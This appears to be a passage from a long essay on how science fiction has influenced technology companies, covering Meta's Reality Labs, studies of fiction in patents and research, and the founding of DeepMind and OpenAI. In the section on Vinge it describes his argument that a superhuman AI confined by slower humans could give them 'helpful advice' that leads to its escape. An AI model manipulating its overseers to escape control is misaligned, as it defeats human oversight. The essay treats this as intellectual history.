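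The remaining explanation, which can't be ruled out, is that Meta was too early. Zuckerberg still thinks that everyday AR glasses will grow out of virtual reality. But people could also say that Autodesk's headset was too early in 1993, and no number of failures can disprove a prediction with no date. Zuckerberg's 2015 prediction did have a date, ten years out. That date has passed, and he still has to reach most of his users through Apple's and Google's phones.

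### What the money bought

Reality Labs did produce useful technology. Its engineers made headsets that track their own position with built-in cameras, without sensors around the room, and that also track the wearer's bare hands. The Meta Ray-Ban Display glasses of 2025 come with a wristband that detects electrical signals in the muscles, so the wearer can control the glasses with small finger movements. Sales of AI glasses have grown while Quest sales have fallen, and Bosworth said the jobs cut from the metaverse would go to wearables.

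It is less clear that this needed $100 billion. Meta's first Ray-Ban glasses had cameras and speakers but no display, so they used little of what the company had learned from headsets. In the third quarter of 2026, the whole division's revenue covered less than a tenth of its costs.

Zuckerberg still has the commercial aim behind the virtual reality plan of 2015, which was to reach people without going through Apple or Google. In September 2026 Meta announced the Muse Charm, a small device that serves this aim by letting people talk to its AI assistant without a phone. For a few years "the metaverse" was the name that employees, investors and journalists could share for this aim, and that name is now "personal superintelligence".

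The shared name helped direct very large sums, but it was not evidence that people wanted the product. Meta had better evidence by late 2022, when its own documents showed visitors leaving Horizon Worlds. Reality Labs' annual loss then grew for three more years. With that experience in mind, some investors now worry about Meta's spending on AI. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* described their fears as overdone but understandable after a "scarring Reality Labs misallocation of capital".

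## Studies of how often fiction influences inventors and researchers

A few researchers have tried to find out how often engineers build something because of a story, which individual cases like Oculus, Siri and the Kindle can't show. They have counted references to fiction in patents and scientific papers, asked scientists what they read, and in one case run an experiment.

### Patents

In 2025 the legal scholars Hrdy and Brean used patents to test the Gernsback hypothesis that stories cause inventions. The best evidence would be a patent in which the inventor credits a story with the idea. But patent law doesn't require inventors to say where an idea came from, and they almost never do so voluntarily. Hrdy and Brean therefore considered four less direct methods.

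The simplest method is to look for devices that appeared in fiction before anyone patented them. John Jacob Astor's novel *A Journey in Other Worlds* (1894) describes trains that huge magnets push and pull along a track, and Alfred Zehden received an American patent for a magnetic train in 1905. Hrdy and Brean think this was probably a coincidence, because many engineers were then experimenting with railways and electromagnets. As with Gernsback's radar, the dates alone don't show that the story influenced the inventor. This method can also miss real influence, because an invention may change so much before it is patented that nobody would recognise the story in it.

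Another method is to look for stories that patents cite. An examiner compares each application with the "prior art", the earlier publications and products used to judge whether an invention is new, and a novel counts as a publication. When Charles Hall tried to patent a waterbed, the examiner turned him down because Robert Heinlein had described a hydraulic bed in *Stranger in a Strange Land* (1961). Hall got his patent after adding technical details. In 2011 Samsung, which Apple was suing, cited the flat tablets in *2001: A Space Odyssey* as evidence that the iPad's design was not new. Neither citation shows that a story influenced an inventor, because the examiner brought up the novel and Samsung's lawyers brought up the film.

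Patents rarely cite fiction, largely because of how patent law works. A story can prove on its own that an invention isn't new only if it contains enough detail for a skilled person to build the device, and few stories do. Applicants have to disclose publications that could defeat their claim, but they can leave out the novel that inspired them if a technical article contains the same information. Examiners spend about 18 hours on an application and will find more relevant material in engineering journals than in novels. The low number of citations is therefore weak evidence of what inventors read.

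Patents can also mention fiction informally, in the description of the invention. Hrdy and Brean searched Google Patents and found 3,791 documents that mention *Star Trek* and 75 that name Isaac Asimov. The database holds more than 100 million documents, so fewer than one in 25,000 mentions *Star Trek*.

Some of these mentions are more meaningful than others. A General Electric patent for a chamber that simulates conditions in space credits Jules Verne's *From the Earth to the Moon* with covering life support and re-entry in some detail. One inventor renamed his database "AC" in tribute to the computer in Asimov's story "The Last Question". A Google patent on web searching names Asimov and one of his novels only as examples of an author and a book. Lawyers write most patents, and one lawyer has recommended science fiction references to liven up the text.

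The New York University patent that uses Neal Stephenson's word "Metaverse" is unusually clear about what it took from *Snow Crash*. It notes that the novel mentions the importance of good tools for creating avatars, "although it does not describe those tools". The inventors took a name and a purpose from Stephenson, but they had to design the tools themselves. They also added figures that act on their own without representing any person.

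The last method looks outside the patent record, at autobiographies, speeches and interviews. This is how we know that Verne inspired the submarine builder Simon Lake. But only well-known inventors leave such evidence, and it can be unreliable, as Martin Cooper's changing story shows. It also rarely shows how much fiction contributed to an invention. Robert Goddard, who patented two rockets in 1914, was at least indirectly inspired by Verne and shared his goal, but used a different design. Verne's travellers go to the Moon in a shell fired from a giant cannon. Goddard realised it was better to turn the cannon round and let a long, controlled explosion push it upwards.

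Hrdy and Brean conclude that there is little evidence that stories pass on useful technical information, and none that they do so on a large scale. If companies often used stories as specifications, one would most expect to see it in patents, even allowing for the legal obstacles. They also argue that because nobody has to mention science fiction in a patent, such mentions show that it matters to some inventors. This argument is reasonable for the General Electric patent, but much less so for a passing reference that a lawyer may have added.

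### Research papers

Scientists can mention a novel in a paper without putting a legal claim at risk. In *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), Jordan, Mubin and colleagues searched for "science fiction" and five variant spellings in 5,812 papers published up to 2017 in the main proceedings of CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. Only 83 papers, or 1.4 per cent, used any of these terms, and 51 of those did so once.

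Jordan and colleagues then read the 83 papers and found that 31 were irrelevant. In some of these, science fiction was just a genre that people in a study said they liked. The remaining 52 papers made up 0.9 per cent of the total. Of these, 31 referred to science fiction in general and 21 named a particular work or author.

A few of the 52 papers used fiction as a source of designs. One suggested borrowing gestures from films, because film-makers have to invent gestures that an audience will understand at once, as John Underkoffler did for *Minority Report*. Others used fiction to introduce their topic, including two papers about robots and computer characters that remark early on that such machines used to exist only in science fiction and are now becoming real. These remarks don't show where the researchers got their ideas.

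These figures are probably too low, because the search missed any paper that discusses *Star Trek* or *Neuromancer* without using the words "science fiction". Interest also may not have grown over time. Of the 83 papers, 33 were published from 2015 to 2017, but the conference was publishing far more papers by then than in its early years.

Later researchers can easily overstate a count like this. Tran (2025), in *Doraemon's Gadget Lab*, wrote that Jordan and colleagues had found 83 papers that used science fiction "as a point of analysis", but 31 of them did not. Tran's own study used fiction deliberately. It examined 379 gadgets from *Doraemon*, a Japanese comic about a robot cat from the future, and found that most were physical objects with a single purpose and that many had effects the user could undo. Tran suggests that designers could learn from this, now that so many products are complicated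 software.

Philipp Jordan, who led the CHI study, also wanted a larger sample. In his doctoral research plan, *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research* (2018), he complained that earlier studies had chosen their material selectively or used too little of it. He later collected 1,647 publications containing the words "science fiction" from the digital library of the engineers' association IEEE, and analysed a random 500 of them. Two people independently classified 125 of these to check that they agreed on each paper's type and how it used fiction.

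*A Meta-Study and Content Analysis of Science Fiction in Computer Science Research* (Jordan, 2019) found that science fiction was a "niche topic" in computer science. References to it appeared mainly in opinion pieces and most often served as inspiration. Researchers cited films more than books, and repeatedly cited the same few works and writers, including *Star Trek*, *Star Wars*, *2001*, *Neuromancer*, Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

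Engineers use opinion pieces to argue about what their field should aim for, so these references best fit two of the five roles, long-term goal and shared name. But a reference shows only that the author found the story worth mentioning when writing, not whether it influenced the author's choice of project.

### Interviews and surveys

Interviews can uncover influences that never appear in a paper. For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading and identified six areas of the researchers' work in which literature played a part. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon 2022) gives examples of each. Most of the six correspond at least roughly to one of the roles a story can play in a company.

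| Area | Example | Closest role |
|---|---|---|
| Research focus | *Neuromancer* made a networking team think about a "cooler interface" | Specification |
| Career choice | Asimov's robot stories drew one researcher to robotics | Recruits |
| Community | A research centre named two common areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks | Shared name |
| Communication | Researchers use films such as *The Terminator* to explain their work, or explain why it is different | Persuasion |
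| Ethics | Andrei Tarkovsky's films helped one researcher think about minds | None |
| Possible futures | Researchers discussed Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars novels as models of society | Long-term goal |

Specification is the weakest match, because the networking team already had its research ideas when *Neuromancer* came out. Dillon writes that claims of direct influence are "very rare" and often turn out to be wrong or less clear than they seem. For example, Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though many people think he invented it in a story.

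Clarke's fiction inspired one serious attempt to build something. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying to design a space elevator, a device for carrying things into space. The attempt followed the process Gernsback described, but it failed.

The names of the common areas suggest that a shared culture can also keep people out. One researcher took them as a sign that she ought to read Asimov and Banks. Dillon worries that such expectations could discourage people with different tastes, particularly since most of the works her interviewees mentioned seem to be by white men from Britain and America.

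Twenty interviews can show that these kinds of influence exist but not how common they are. Fleischmann and Templeton acknowledged the same limit in *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers*, research they presented in 2009 based on interviews with fourteen people at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They found ten groups of influences on people's careers, including science fiction, the space programme, school, family, the job market and luck. They also warned that people often can't tell which of many childhood influences made the difference.

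The largest figures come from astronomy. For *Evidencing the Interaction Between Science Fiction Enthusiasm and Career Aspirations* (2022), Stanway put up a poster at Britain's national astronomy meeting and asked people to place a sticker on a chart to show how much they liked science fiction and how far it had influenced their "career or life choices". Of the 239 respondents, 223 (93 per cent) expressed an interest in science fiction and 164 (69 per cent) said it had influenced those choices.

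The poster was about science fiction, so it probably attracted fans, and people could see where others had put their stickers. But even if everyone who ignored the poster would have said that science fiction had no influence on them, the 164 who reported an influence would still be about a quarter of the 643 people who attended in person. That is a lot of people, although the question covered life choices as well as careers.

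An earlier survey that Stanway cites gave a very different result. Of 575 people interested in both science and the television series *Doctor Who*, between 75 and 78 per cent of those who answered said the series had not affected their career or education. The two results are compatible, since a single series probably matters less than a whole genre, and only about a third of the *Doctor Who* group worked in science. In a survey of Stanway's department at Warwick, 29 of 36 people said they were fans of science fiction or had been inspired by it. Several said that real events such as the Moon landings had mattered more to them, and some had been interested in science before science fiction.

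Recruitment is still the best supported of the five roles. The evidence comes from several independent groups of scientists, but all of it is self-reported. None of it shows that companies would have been short of engineers without science fiction. Someone who loved *Star Trek* as a child might have become an engineer anyway, and if not, another equally good engineer might have filled the job.

### Measuring an effect

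Two studies tried to measure what happens after people watch science fiction. In one, *Consumers’ reaction to sci-fi as a source of information for technological development*, Messeni Petruzzelli, Mora and colleagues (2024) studied *Black Mirror*, a series of separate stories about technology, usually with unhappy endings. They suggested that companies might learn from viewers' reactions whether people would want a technology that doesn't yet exist. They compared Twitter activity about the technologies in the series, and related patent filings, before and after each episode first aired.

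In most cases, people's engagement with the technology on Twitter changed significantly after the episode. In fewer cases, the average number of related patents filed per day also changed significantly. A statistically significant change is one that chance alone would rarely produce, but it may be small, and filings may have risen or fallen.

A change in filings could also have other causes. The writers of *Black Mirror* choose technologies that are already in the news, and companies may be filing more patents on these regardless of the series. A patent application takes time to prepare, so one filed within days of an episode probably describes work the company had already done. If a study tests many technologies, a few will probably show a change by chance.

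Only this study looks for an effect of fiction on companies through their customers, so it is relevant to persuasion. It doesn't show that any manager or investor changed a decision. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of the research, concludes that science fiction gives people a common frame for thinking about AI and robots, but that its effects on people vary greatly with the context.

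The other study is an experiment on creativity. Companies that use Brian David Johnson's science fiction prototyping assume that fiction helps employees think of new ideas. Marozzo, Crupi and colleagues (2024) tested a similar assumption in *The impact of watching science fiction on the creativity of individuals*. They randomly assigned university students to watch about 45 minutes of either *The Expanse*, a series about a colonised solar system, or *The Rig*, a thriller set on an oil platform. The students then suggested as many ways as they could to improve waste management in their city. Three judges rated the ideas from 1 to 7 on originality, number, variety and detail.

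Among the 204 students in the final analysis, those who watched *The Expanse* averaged 2.98 and those who watched *The Rig* averaged 2.68. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), but the effect seemed to depend on the students' field of study.

| Students | *The Expanse* | *The Rig* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 3.60 | 2.34 | +1.26 |
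| Other subjects | 2.37 | 3.02 | −0.65 |

This interaction between subject and series was statistically significant. It accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in scores that the other factors leave unexplained (partial eta squared of about 0.07, calculated from the test result in the paper).

The result is much less reliable than it looks. The paper reports figures for each group that it labels standard deviations, but they match its other results only if they are really standard errors, which get smaller as a group gets larger. Group sizes calculated from these figures suggest that only about five science and engineering students watched *The Expanse*, while about seventy watched *The Rig*. The most encouraging score in the study may therefore come from a handful of people. Random assignment of individuals would almost never produce such an uneven split. The paper also reports that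 248 students took part, but the exclusions it lists account for only 34 of the 44 missing from the analysis.

*The Rig* was also an imperfect comparison, because students rated it 3.5 out of 7 for how far it was based on science fiction. Even a reliable result would show only that watching an episode affects students' ideas about rubbish collection within the next hour. Students who were more familiar with science fiction did not score significantly differently, so the data do not support Marozzo and colleagues' suggestion that companies could look for job candidates who like the genre.

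### What a better test would need

A better study would need a comparison group. Stanway's figure of 93 per cent would mean little if science fiction were just as popular in other professions. To find out whether science fiction affects inventions, researchers could compare inventors who read it with inventors of the same age and training who don't, and see whether the two groups work on different things.

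Even then, readers might differ from non-readers in other ways, since a curious child may be drawn to both novels and electronics. It would help to find cases where chance determined who saw a story. For example, if a television series reached some towns years before others, researchers could compare the later careers of children who grew up in the two groups of towns.

The study would also have to include failures, such as Minsky's space elevator, as well as successes, such as Lake's submarine. Ten successful products that began with someone reading a novel would be impressive if only twelve projects had begun that way, but not if a thousand had. Researchers would therefore need to start from a list of projects that companies began, including those they cancelled, and compare the success rates of projects that were inspired by fiction and projects that weren't.

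Finally, the evidence of influence should date from before the invention. Researchers could ask engineering students what they are reading now and contact them again in twenty years. Companies' old emails and planning documents would give quicker results, but researchers would need to read a complete set, not just search for the names of famous novels.

Hrdy and Brean suggest using AI to match passages from science fiction with patents. This would find many more resemblances than people can find by hand, but it would have the same weakness as any comparison of dates. Researchers could reduce that weakness by also checking patents from the years just before each story came out. If those patents resemble the story as closely as the later ones do, the writer was probably describing what engineers were already working on.

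## Science fiction in the founding of the AGI labs

Because one of OpenAI's founders sued another, researchers studying why the company exists can read its founders' emails and hear them testify under oath, evidence that is seldom available for a company. The founders of the AGI labs loved many of the same novels and series as the people who built the Kindle and Alexa. Several of them had also come across a prediction about machines that design better machines, which the novelist Vernor Vinge did more than any other writer to spread.

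### Vinge's singularity

In March 1993 Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who wrote *True Names*, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The new intelligences would then drive technical progress themselves, including the creation of still greater intelligences, faster than people could follow. He called the point at which people's existing models of the world stop working the singularity. He had first published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list on his website.

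Vinge took the central argument from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing. In a 1965 paper, Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

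Good thought that fiction writers had noticed this before scientists. He remarked that people seldom made the point "outside of science fiction", which he considered sometimes worth taking seriously. flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reproduces the remark and traces the paper to talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. Vinge's long quotation from the paper leaves the remark out. Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so ideas passed both ways between researchers and storytellers.

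Vinge admired Good's argument but thought he had missed its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge considered several ways of staying safe and rejected them all. He argued that if governments banned such machines, someone else would build one first, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage. He also doubted that people could keep the machine locked away. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoner could surely offer the masters some "helpful advice" that led to an escape. Vinge also rejected built-in rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted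 rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones.

He admitted that the singularity might never happen. His dates depended on hardware improving at a steady rate. If single neurons did much more computing than most researchers believed, the machines of the time might be ten billion times less powerful than a brain, and progress could stall long before they matched it.

Vinge suggested that science fiction writers had felt the problem first, because they try to describe future technology in detail and had run into "an opaque wall across the future". He got around this in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) by having the laws of nature prevent superhuman minds from existing in our part of the galaxy. Elsewhere in the galaxy, scientists unknowingly set off a hostile power called the Blight.

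### Yudkowsky and the Singularity Summit

Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* says that Vinge's two essays contain basically every concept that AI engineers and their critics still argue about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American who never went to college, did more than any other reader to turn those concepts into an organisation. As a teenager he came across the singularity in a collection of Vinge's short fiction, in the author's notes on a story rather than the story itself.

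In an essay he dated to 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with a calculation. He assumed that computers double in speed every two years while people do the research. Once machines as clever as people take over, the first doubling still takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, is four years, by which time the speed would be infinite.

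Physical limits would stop this well before infinity. The model also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. If each one took twice as much as the last, the faster machines would only keep up with the extra work, and doublings would still arrive every two years. Yudkowsky later treated this as an unsolved question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he begins with Good's paragraph and asks how fast intelligence would grow if machines kept reinvesting it in improving themselves.

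In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and at first he wanted to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible. The *Rationality Reading Group*, a summary of his autobiographical posts, explains that he dismissed the danger because he had a history of being rewarded for believing that intelligence matters more than experience or wisdom. He later concluded that most possible superhuman machines would be disastrous, and the institute turned to preventing that outcome.

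A reader of *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noticed that the 1996 essay mentions the institute, which didn't exist until four years later. This seems to be because the earliest copy anyone there could find was one Yudkowsky had updated in 2000.

From 2006 the institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky started with the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the three founders of a new London company called DeepMind, spoke at the Summit in San Francisco and wanted to meet Thiel. Hassabis talked to him about chess at a party. Thiel invited them back to present their plan and became their first large investor. Another early backer was Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, who had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky.

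OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", partly by helping DeepMind to get funded. Altman was exaggerating and needling Yudkowsky, who by then wanted AGI research stopped. But his claim about funding is plausible, because the institute's conference brought DeepMind's founders and Thiel together. Fiction therefore helped to persuade a funder, though only indirectly. Vinge's book drew in Yudkowsky, whose conference attracted Thiel. Thiel also had his own reasons to invest. According to a *Book review* on LessWrong of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis, he liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because so few other people believed in it. By late 2012 he thought AI was too expensive and too mainstream, and he declined to invest more.

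### What Hassabis read

Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". His interest in AI went back to the 1990s. When Stanford's president asked him in 2026 what connected the stages of his career, he said that as a teenager "probably I read too much science fiction", according to a transcript published by McDowell (2026). In the same answer he named biographies of Turing and the physicist Richard Feynman, and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's nonfiction book about minds, mathematics and music. His boss at the games company Bullfrog had given him Hofstadter's book, according to *Book Review*, a review of Mallaby's biography in a newsletter about AI books.

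Hassabis has praised Iain M. Banks's Culture series, nine books published from 1987 to 2012, more than any other novels as a picture of the future. On Google DeepMind's podcast in 2024, he said he had read the first, *Consider Phlebas*, while working on the game *Theme Park*, and that the series was still the best optimistic depiction of life after AGI. Banks was better known for his literary novels, published as Iain Banks, which sold four or five times as well as his science fiction. Spufford (2013), in *Iain M Banks’ Universe*, calls the science fiction his "subsidised labour of love".

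The Culture is a society of humans, robots and immensely intelligent machines called Minds, spread across the galaxy in giant ships and artificial worlds. The Minds run nearly everything and can talk to millions of people at once. Nobody has to work and there is no money, because machines can make whatever anyone wants. People live for centuries and spend their time on games, parties, art and love affairs, and a few of them help the Minds to interfere in less fortunate civilisations. The Minds are kind and often funny, and give their ships names such as *Of Course I Still Love You*.

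This gave Hassabis a long-term goal but no specification. The Culture is already thousands of years old when the novels begin, and Banks says little about how anyone made the Minds benevolent, the problem that worried Good and Vinge. Banks also presents a case against the Culture through the hero of *Consider Phlebas*, who fights it because he thinks its people have surrendered to their machines.

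Some of Hassabis's public predictions resemble the series. In *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, Wilkins (2025) reported Hassabis's claim that AGI would let people start colonizing the galaxy in 2030. But galactic colonies are common in science fiction, so this is weak evidence that he was thinking of Banks in particular. The podcast is better evidence, although in it he was recalling a book he had read about thirty years earlier.

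Another novel seems to have affected his strategy more directly. In Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* (1985), the military trains a brilliant boy, Ender Wiggin, on a space station, where he plays battle games to prepare for an alien invasion. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Hassabis strongly identifies with Ender. Mallaby reports that Hassabis imagined gathering a small group of elite scientists at a secluded research centre to build superintelligence safely, which Mallaby describes as a mixture of Ender's station and the Manhattan Project. The idea, which came up in conversation from time to time, depended on a "singleton", a single project that would build the technology with no competitor to hurry it.

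The Manhattan Project, which was real, could have inspired the same plan on its own. Card's novel is also an odd recommendation for secret projects, because Ender's commanders tell him that his final battles are simulations, and he learns only afterwards that he has wiped out a real species.

### What else shaped DeepMind's plan

Mallaby's account draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. That makes it detailed, but also dependent on how Hassabis now sees his past. The original business plan is a record from the time. Barrington, in *The Infinity Machine by Sebastian Mallaby (2026)*, a summary that he drafted with the help of AI, says it presented AGI as the answer to an "ingenuity gap". Problems such as stabilising the financial system after the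 crash of 2008, or feeding a growing population, were outrunning people's ability to solve them. The phrase is also the title of a nonfiction book by the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon. (New Statesman (2026) dates the plan to 2020, ten years too late.)

Hassabis recalls a shorter version of the plan, which confused the British investors he first approached: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." He meant mainly science and medicine by "everything else." In a dialogue with Manyika, he describes himself as a scientist first, driven by a wish to understand the world.

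His work experience explains much more of what DeepMind did first. Digitopoly's *Book Review* (2026) describes him as a chess prodigy from the age of six. He joined the games company after finishing school at 16 and founded his own, Elixir Studios, after university. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience, partly to look to the brain for ideas for algorithms. In 2007 he showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, had also lost the ability to imagine rich new scenes.

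DeepMind tested its programs on games, which are difficult enough to be interesting, have clear scores, and can be played any number of times. The first was Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth. DeepMind's program received only the 20,000 or so pixels on the screen, while its computer opponent could read the ball's position directly. The program had to learn from the score alone which movements of the bat were useful. For months it lost every game 21–0, and the company was running out of money when the program won its first point. It was soon winning whole games. Hassabis says that he would have worked on AI in a university or elsewhere if the company had failed.

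### Musk, Page and the emails of 2015

Elon Musk was another early investor in DeepMind. He told CNBC in June 2014 that he had put money into AI companies to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology, and he mentioned the film *The Terminator*, in which a military computer system tries to exterminate humanity. His investment may have backfired. The LessWrong *Book review* reports that he bragged about it to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, which may have helped to interest Google in buying the company. Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself, but Hassabis sold it to Google in 2014, mainly because Google could promise enough computing power. Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing.

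Musk and Altman started OpenAI in December 2015. Musk left in 2018, and in 2024 he sued, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its mission as a non-profit. On 28 April 2026 he told a jury in Oakland, California, about a conversation with Page in 2015. He said Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and, when Musk worried about the risks, called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over future digital life. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'," Musk testified (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

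Musk also used fiction to describe the outcomes he feared and hoped for. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against ‘Terminator outcome’ in OpenAI testimony* (2026), he said that AI "could kill us all" and that he wanted "a Gene Roddenberry outcome, like Star Trek". Google and Amazon had modeled products on the computer in *Star Trek*, but Musk meant the show's whole society, in which people have advanced machines and remain in charge.

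Musk was speaking under oath, but about events more than ten years old, in support of his own lawsuit, and while he owned a competing AI company. The emails he and Altman exchanged while planning OpenAI are better evidence. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit. A month later he proposed creating the first general AI, using it to give power to individuals, and treating safety as a basic requirement, and Musk agreed.

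Neither email mentions a film or novel but, as with Zuckerberg's 2015 email about virtual reality, the omission proves little. Musk was already using *The Terminator* to explain his fears in the CNBC interview, a year before the emails, so he didn't invent the comparison for the jury. No similar early record exists for the *Star Trek* half of his testimony. Both men had also recommended a nonfiction book, *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which develops the line of argument that Good began. The book is at least as likely a source of their fears as *The Terminator*, and the film may only have been an easy way to explain them.

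The emails fit Musk's story about Page less well. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013, while the *New York Times* places it at one in July 2015. If the newspaper is right, Altman had proposed the lab about two months before the insult. If Isaacson is right, the quarrel could have contributed, but two years passed before anyone acted on it. Either way, the emails support Musk's broader claim that he and Altman didn't want Google to build AGI first.

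Altman similarly testified that he and his colleagues had started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". He was using the argument against Musk, who he said had demanded total control of a planned for-profit company in 2017.

On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. That verdict doesn't settle which account is right. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal.

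### Names and recruits

Musk takes many of his names from fiction. SpaceX lands its rockets on floating platforms named after ships in Banks's novels, including *Of Course I Still Love You*, and in 2018 Musk called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described. He and Hassabis admired the same novels but ended up running rival labs. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found a third lab, Anthropic, has also written about Banks. A shared picture of the goal did not help these men coordinate their work, although Neal Stephenson's Hieroglyph Theory suggests that it would.

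Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink, borrows more than a name from the Culture novels. Characters in the novels have a "neural lace", a mesh that grows around the brain and connects it to machines, and Musk was telling people they needed one before he announced the company. In court he described Neuralink's aim as AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis". Vinge had made a related proposal in 1993, when he suggested that connecting people closely to computers might be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than building it from scratch, because human brains already work. But engineers had been developing brain implants for decades, and Neuralink's trials involve patients with serious medical needs, so fiction explains Musk's long-term goal better than it explains the device.

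Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, is named after a Martian verb in Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land* that means to understand something completely. xAI said in 2023 that it had modelled the chatbot on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic series. The series may have influenced Grok's jokes, but xAI had an obvious commercial reason to launch a chatbot a year after ChatGPT.

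Fiction has also brought people into AI safety research. From 2010 to 2015 Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* online, a very long retelling in which Harry, adopted by a scientist, investigates magic by experiment. Yudkowsky wanted to teach readers to reason better, and many of them went on to read his essays about AI. In surveys of LessWrong's users, a sizeable minority said the story had led them to the site. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that supports work on risks to humanity, gave $28,000 to distribute printed copies to winners of mathematical olympiads. The grant is evidence from the time of what its donors expected fiction to do, but it doesn't show how many of the students became researchers.

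### Deep learning and competition with Google

Advances in deep learning might have led people to found the labs even without any of these stories. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on examples, became the leading method in AI after 2012, when a network built at the University of Toronto easily won an image-recognition contest.

This explanation doesn't fit DeepMind, because its founders started two years too early. According to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026), machines in 2010 could not reliably tell a cat from a dog. Google was not yet a competitor to worry about either. The founders needed another reason to think AGI was worth attempting, and an investor who didn't mind that hardly anyone agreed. Fiction was one of Hassabis's reasons, along with games, neuroscience and Hofstadter. Without the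 Singularity Summit, he would probably have continued the same research, but perhaps in a university and with less money.

Deep learning explains much more about OpenAI than science fiction does. By 2015 Google, Facebook and the Chinese search company Baidu had large AI laboratories, and the method was improving quickly. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build the Toronto network, left Google to co-found OpenAI. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. Some company would almost certainly have built large language models even if OpenAI had never existed.

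Its founders' fear of Google, rather than commercial competition, explains why OpenAI began as a non-profit with no product and why Musk gave it at least $38 million. That fear made sense only to people who already believed that AGI was possible and that whoever built it first would gain enormous power. Most of the industry in 2015 was competing over advertising, search and speech recognition. The founders' belief came largely from the line of argument that ran from Good through Vinge and Yudkowsky to Bostrom. The non-profit form didn't last long. By 2017 the founders had realized they needed more computing power than donations could pay for and had begun to discuss a for-profit company.

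Fear of the story's ending also led people to build competing labs. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman backed OpenAI after hearing DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board, and Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him. OpenAI's existence ended any chance of a singleton. In his first email, Altman had repeated Vinge's argument against a ban almost exactly: somebody will build the machine anyway, so it had better be us. He could have reached this argument without Vinge, since the scientists of the real Manhattan Project had reasoned the same way about Germany.

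The argument came up again in February 2018, when Musk told OpenAI's staff that he was leaving to pursue AGI elsewhere. Josh Achiam, now the company's chief futurist, testified that Musk wanted to build it very fast because he feared what others would do with it. Achiam objected that this was reckless. He said nobody knew then whether a program could become superintelligent overnight or whether that was only science fiction. Musk called him a jackass, and colleagues later gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy. Achiam's stake in OpenAI is worth more than $50 million, so he was not a neutral witness, but his account fits Musk's founding of xAI five years later as a competitor to the labs he distrusted.

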